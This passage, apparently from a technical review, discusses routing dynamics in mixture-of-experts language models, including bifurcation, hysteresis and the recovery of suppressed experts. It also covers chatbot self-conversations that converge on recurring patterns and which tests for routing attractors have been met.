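With no bias, the outcome depends on whether reinforcement is stronger than decay. If $a$ is at most $2\gamma T$, the load becomes even from any starting point. If $a$ is larger, the even load becomes unstable and two attractors appear, each favouring a different expert. This change in the number or stability of resting states is called a bifurcation. For $\gamma = T = 1$ and $a = 4$, the attractors are at about 3.83 and −3.83, and the favoured expert gets about 98% of the tokens.

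The model also has hysteresis. With these values, the bias has to exceed about 1.07 in the other direction before the favoured expert changes. Kiselev confirmed this behaviour in simulations that routed batches of tokens, where the same bias gave different loads depending on whether it had been rising or falling. Load balancing that pushes back against an uneven load with strength $\rho$ reduces $a$ to $a - \rho$, so a strength of 2 is enough to remove the hysteresis in this example.

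These equations treat all tokens alike and leave out what the experts learn. Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts and one active expert per input. A strong bias made the router use mostly one expert, and a balancing penalty reduced this imbalance. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the penalty also largely prevented the loss of accuracy. These experiments illustrate the feedback but don't test the predicted thresholds. Hard selection can also leave an expert permanently idle, because an expert that never runs may get no useful training signal.

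A long collapse need not be an attractor, as Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show. When an expert's probability $x$ is close to zero, training changes it very slowly:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\,\Gamma$$

Here $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the gradients favour the expert's recovery. If $\Gamma$ stays roughly constant, lowering the expert's starting probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 about doubles the recovery time. If $\Gamma$ is proportional to $x$, the same change makes recovery take about 100 times as long. In a simplified model where all inputs have the same target and the experts can learn freely, every expert eventually settles at a probability above zero. An observer who stopped too early could mistake the slow recovery for a stable collapse.

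Xu, Deng and Zeng then tested recovery in a six-layer transformer with eight experts per layer. They suppressed one expert at a time to an average probability of 0.5 to 4%, and counted it as recovered when it reached 5% at two consecutive checks. With ordinary training, the average recovery time was 796 steps, with experts that hadn't recovered by step 1,024 counted as taking 1,024 steps. For one class of text, they removed the difference between the router gradients of the suppressed expert and a competitor. This raised the average recovery time by 44 steps, or by 59 in a version that limited how many tokens each expert could process. The gradients therefore help suppressed experts recover, but the study lacks a control that changes other gradients by the same amount.

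*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measures persistence during training more directly, as the share of test tokens that keep the same top expert between checkpoints 200 steps apart. Routing became stable early, especially when the training data contained more repetition. This could reflect an attractor, but routing would also stabilise if updates became smaller.

All these results concern how a router learns. The router's weights stop changing when training ends, so an attractor in training can explain why a finished model favours certain experts, but not why it keeps using them throughout a particular text.

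### Conversations that end in the same pattern

Two copies of a chatbot left to talk without a task often drift towards a pattern typical of that model. In 30-turn conversations, copies of GPT-5.2 kept designing and refining procedures, while other models shifted to spiritual language or kept saying goodbye. The patterns were roughly consistent across five opening prompts, which is some evidence of convergence, although all five were similar invitations to talk freely.

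When GPT-5.2 was told not to design systems, the conversation started more naturally, but it had produced an elaborate decision procedure by turn 22. When the prompt also named climbing as the topic, the conversation stayed on climbing. The pattern can therefore return after an instruction disrupts it, but a specific enough input can prevent it.

No one seems to have published measurements of routing in these conversations. Similar routing in the final turns would by itself be weak evidence of an attractor, because nearly identical farewells should be routed to similar experts. A better test would adapt the topic-change experiment by inserting the same message into conversations with different histories.

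### Which tests routing has met

Routing has met all three tests only during training, and only in Kiselev's two-expert model and its simulations. For a finished model with standard routers, no test has given a positive result. Hysteresis in the router alone is impossible, but the router could still be part of an attractor that includes the text and the stored keys and values. The four-run experiment on digits would test this most directly, because it can give the model the same text after different routing histories.
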